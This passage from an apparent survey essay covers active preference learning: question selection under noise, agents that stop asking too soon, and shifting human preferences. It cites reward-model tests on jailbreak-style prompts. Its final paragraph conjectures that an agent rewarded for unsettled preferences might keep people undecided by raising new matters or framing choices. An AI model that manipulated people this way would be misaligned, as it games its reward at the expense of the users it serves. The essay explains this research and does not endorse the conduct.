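An agent may have good reason to return to a question like this, but it needs to find out something else, such as who is answering or why, rather than ask the same thing again. *JUCAL* gives similar advice for prediction in general when aleatoric uncertainty dominates.

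The estimated range would make a poor exploration bonus. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it measures hidden context rather than a lack of data, so it may remain wide however many answers the agent collects. Rewarding the agent for finding a wide range would repeat the mistake of rewarding an option because its payments vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use the range to make the agent cautious. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. One version of their method did so 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their average value, but only 13% when it ranked them by a value near the bottom of the range. Ranking by the lower value didn't affect how well it judged helpfulness on harmless prompts.

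### Stopping too soon

An agent that treats all persistent disagreement as noise makes the opposite error. In the example of the students and the grant, the chatbot has estimated after 400 comparisons that about 80% of students prefer answers without the grant, give or take two percentage points. If it assumes that all students want the same thing and sometimes answer carelessly, it has almost no epistemic uncertainty left. It stops asking and leaves out the grant, so about a fifth of the students lose something they may badly need.

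Overestimating noise has a similar effect. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot that chooses questions by information gain should stop asking when no question is worth its cost. If a question costs 0.05 bits, the cleaning question is worth asking when answers are 95% reliable. But if the robot thinks they are only 60% reliable, it expects to gain just 0.03 bits, so it never asks and never learns that its owner has a clear preference.

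Even a robot with the right model can stop too soon if it looks only one question ahead. After one answer about cleaning, it is 95% sure. A second answer can confirm the first or bring the odds back to even. Neither result would give the robot a reason to switch, so the second answer alone is worth nothing. Two more answers would raise its chance of being right from 95% to 99.3%, but a robot that values answers one at a time will not ask for them.

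People may also change their minds, sometimes because the questions made them think. Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the information-gain method usually recovered and went on to outperform random questions. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse, because they chose questions based on outdated answers. An agent that had already stopped asking questions would not have noticed the change.

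Of the two errors, asking too much is easier to notice, because people will complain about a robot that keeps asking about mugs. A robot that has stopped asking looks confident, and it no longer collects the answers that would show it to be wrong. A designer can guard against this by having the robot choose a small share of its questions at random or return to old questions from time to time, though some of these questions will turn out to be useless.

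### From televisions to people

Much of the mathematics carries over from mazes to questions, but several features of the maze experiments have no close counterpart here.

An agent can watch a noisy television indefinitely, but its questions take up people's time, so designers usually limit how many it can ask. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used 700 human answers for each robot task. With a limit, bad questions waste some of the available answers but can't occupy the agent forever. Many experiments also draw questions from a fixed pool and use each one only once, which prevents repetition, though the agent can still pick many similar questions.

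Most value learners also choose each question by its immediate score. A maze agent can learn to cross several rooms to reach the television, but few of the systems above plan this way to reach a confusing question. RUNE comes closest, because its agent learns to move towards states its reward models disagree about. A fair test would give such an agent a teacher who answers at random about one region of its world, and measure how much time the agent spends there as the answers accumulate. The scripted teacher in Liang and colleagues' experiments never answered this way.

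The best direct evidence that noise can trap these agents is Bıyık and colleagues' user study, in which a standard method repeatedly had people choose between options they couldn't tell apart. This wasted questions in 15-question sessions, a much milder failure than an agent never leaving the TV screen.

Unlike a maze agent, an agent that regularly interacts with people and earns a bonus for unsettled preferences might also gain by raising matters they have never thought about, or by presenting choices in ways that keep them undecided. This would resemble the box that manufactures puzzles for an agent seeking compression progress. The idea is a conjecture, and none of these experiments gave an agent the means to try it.
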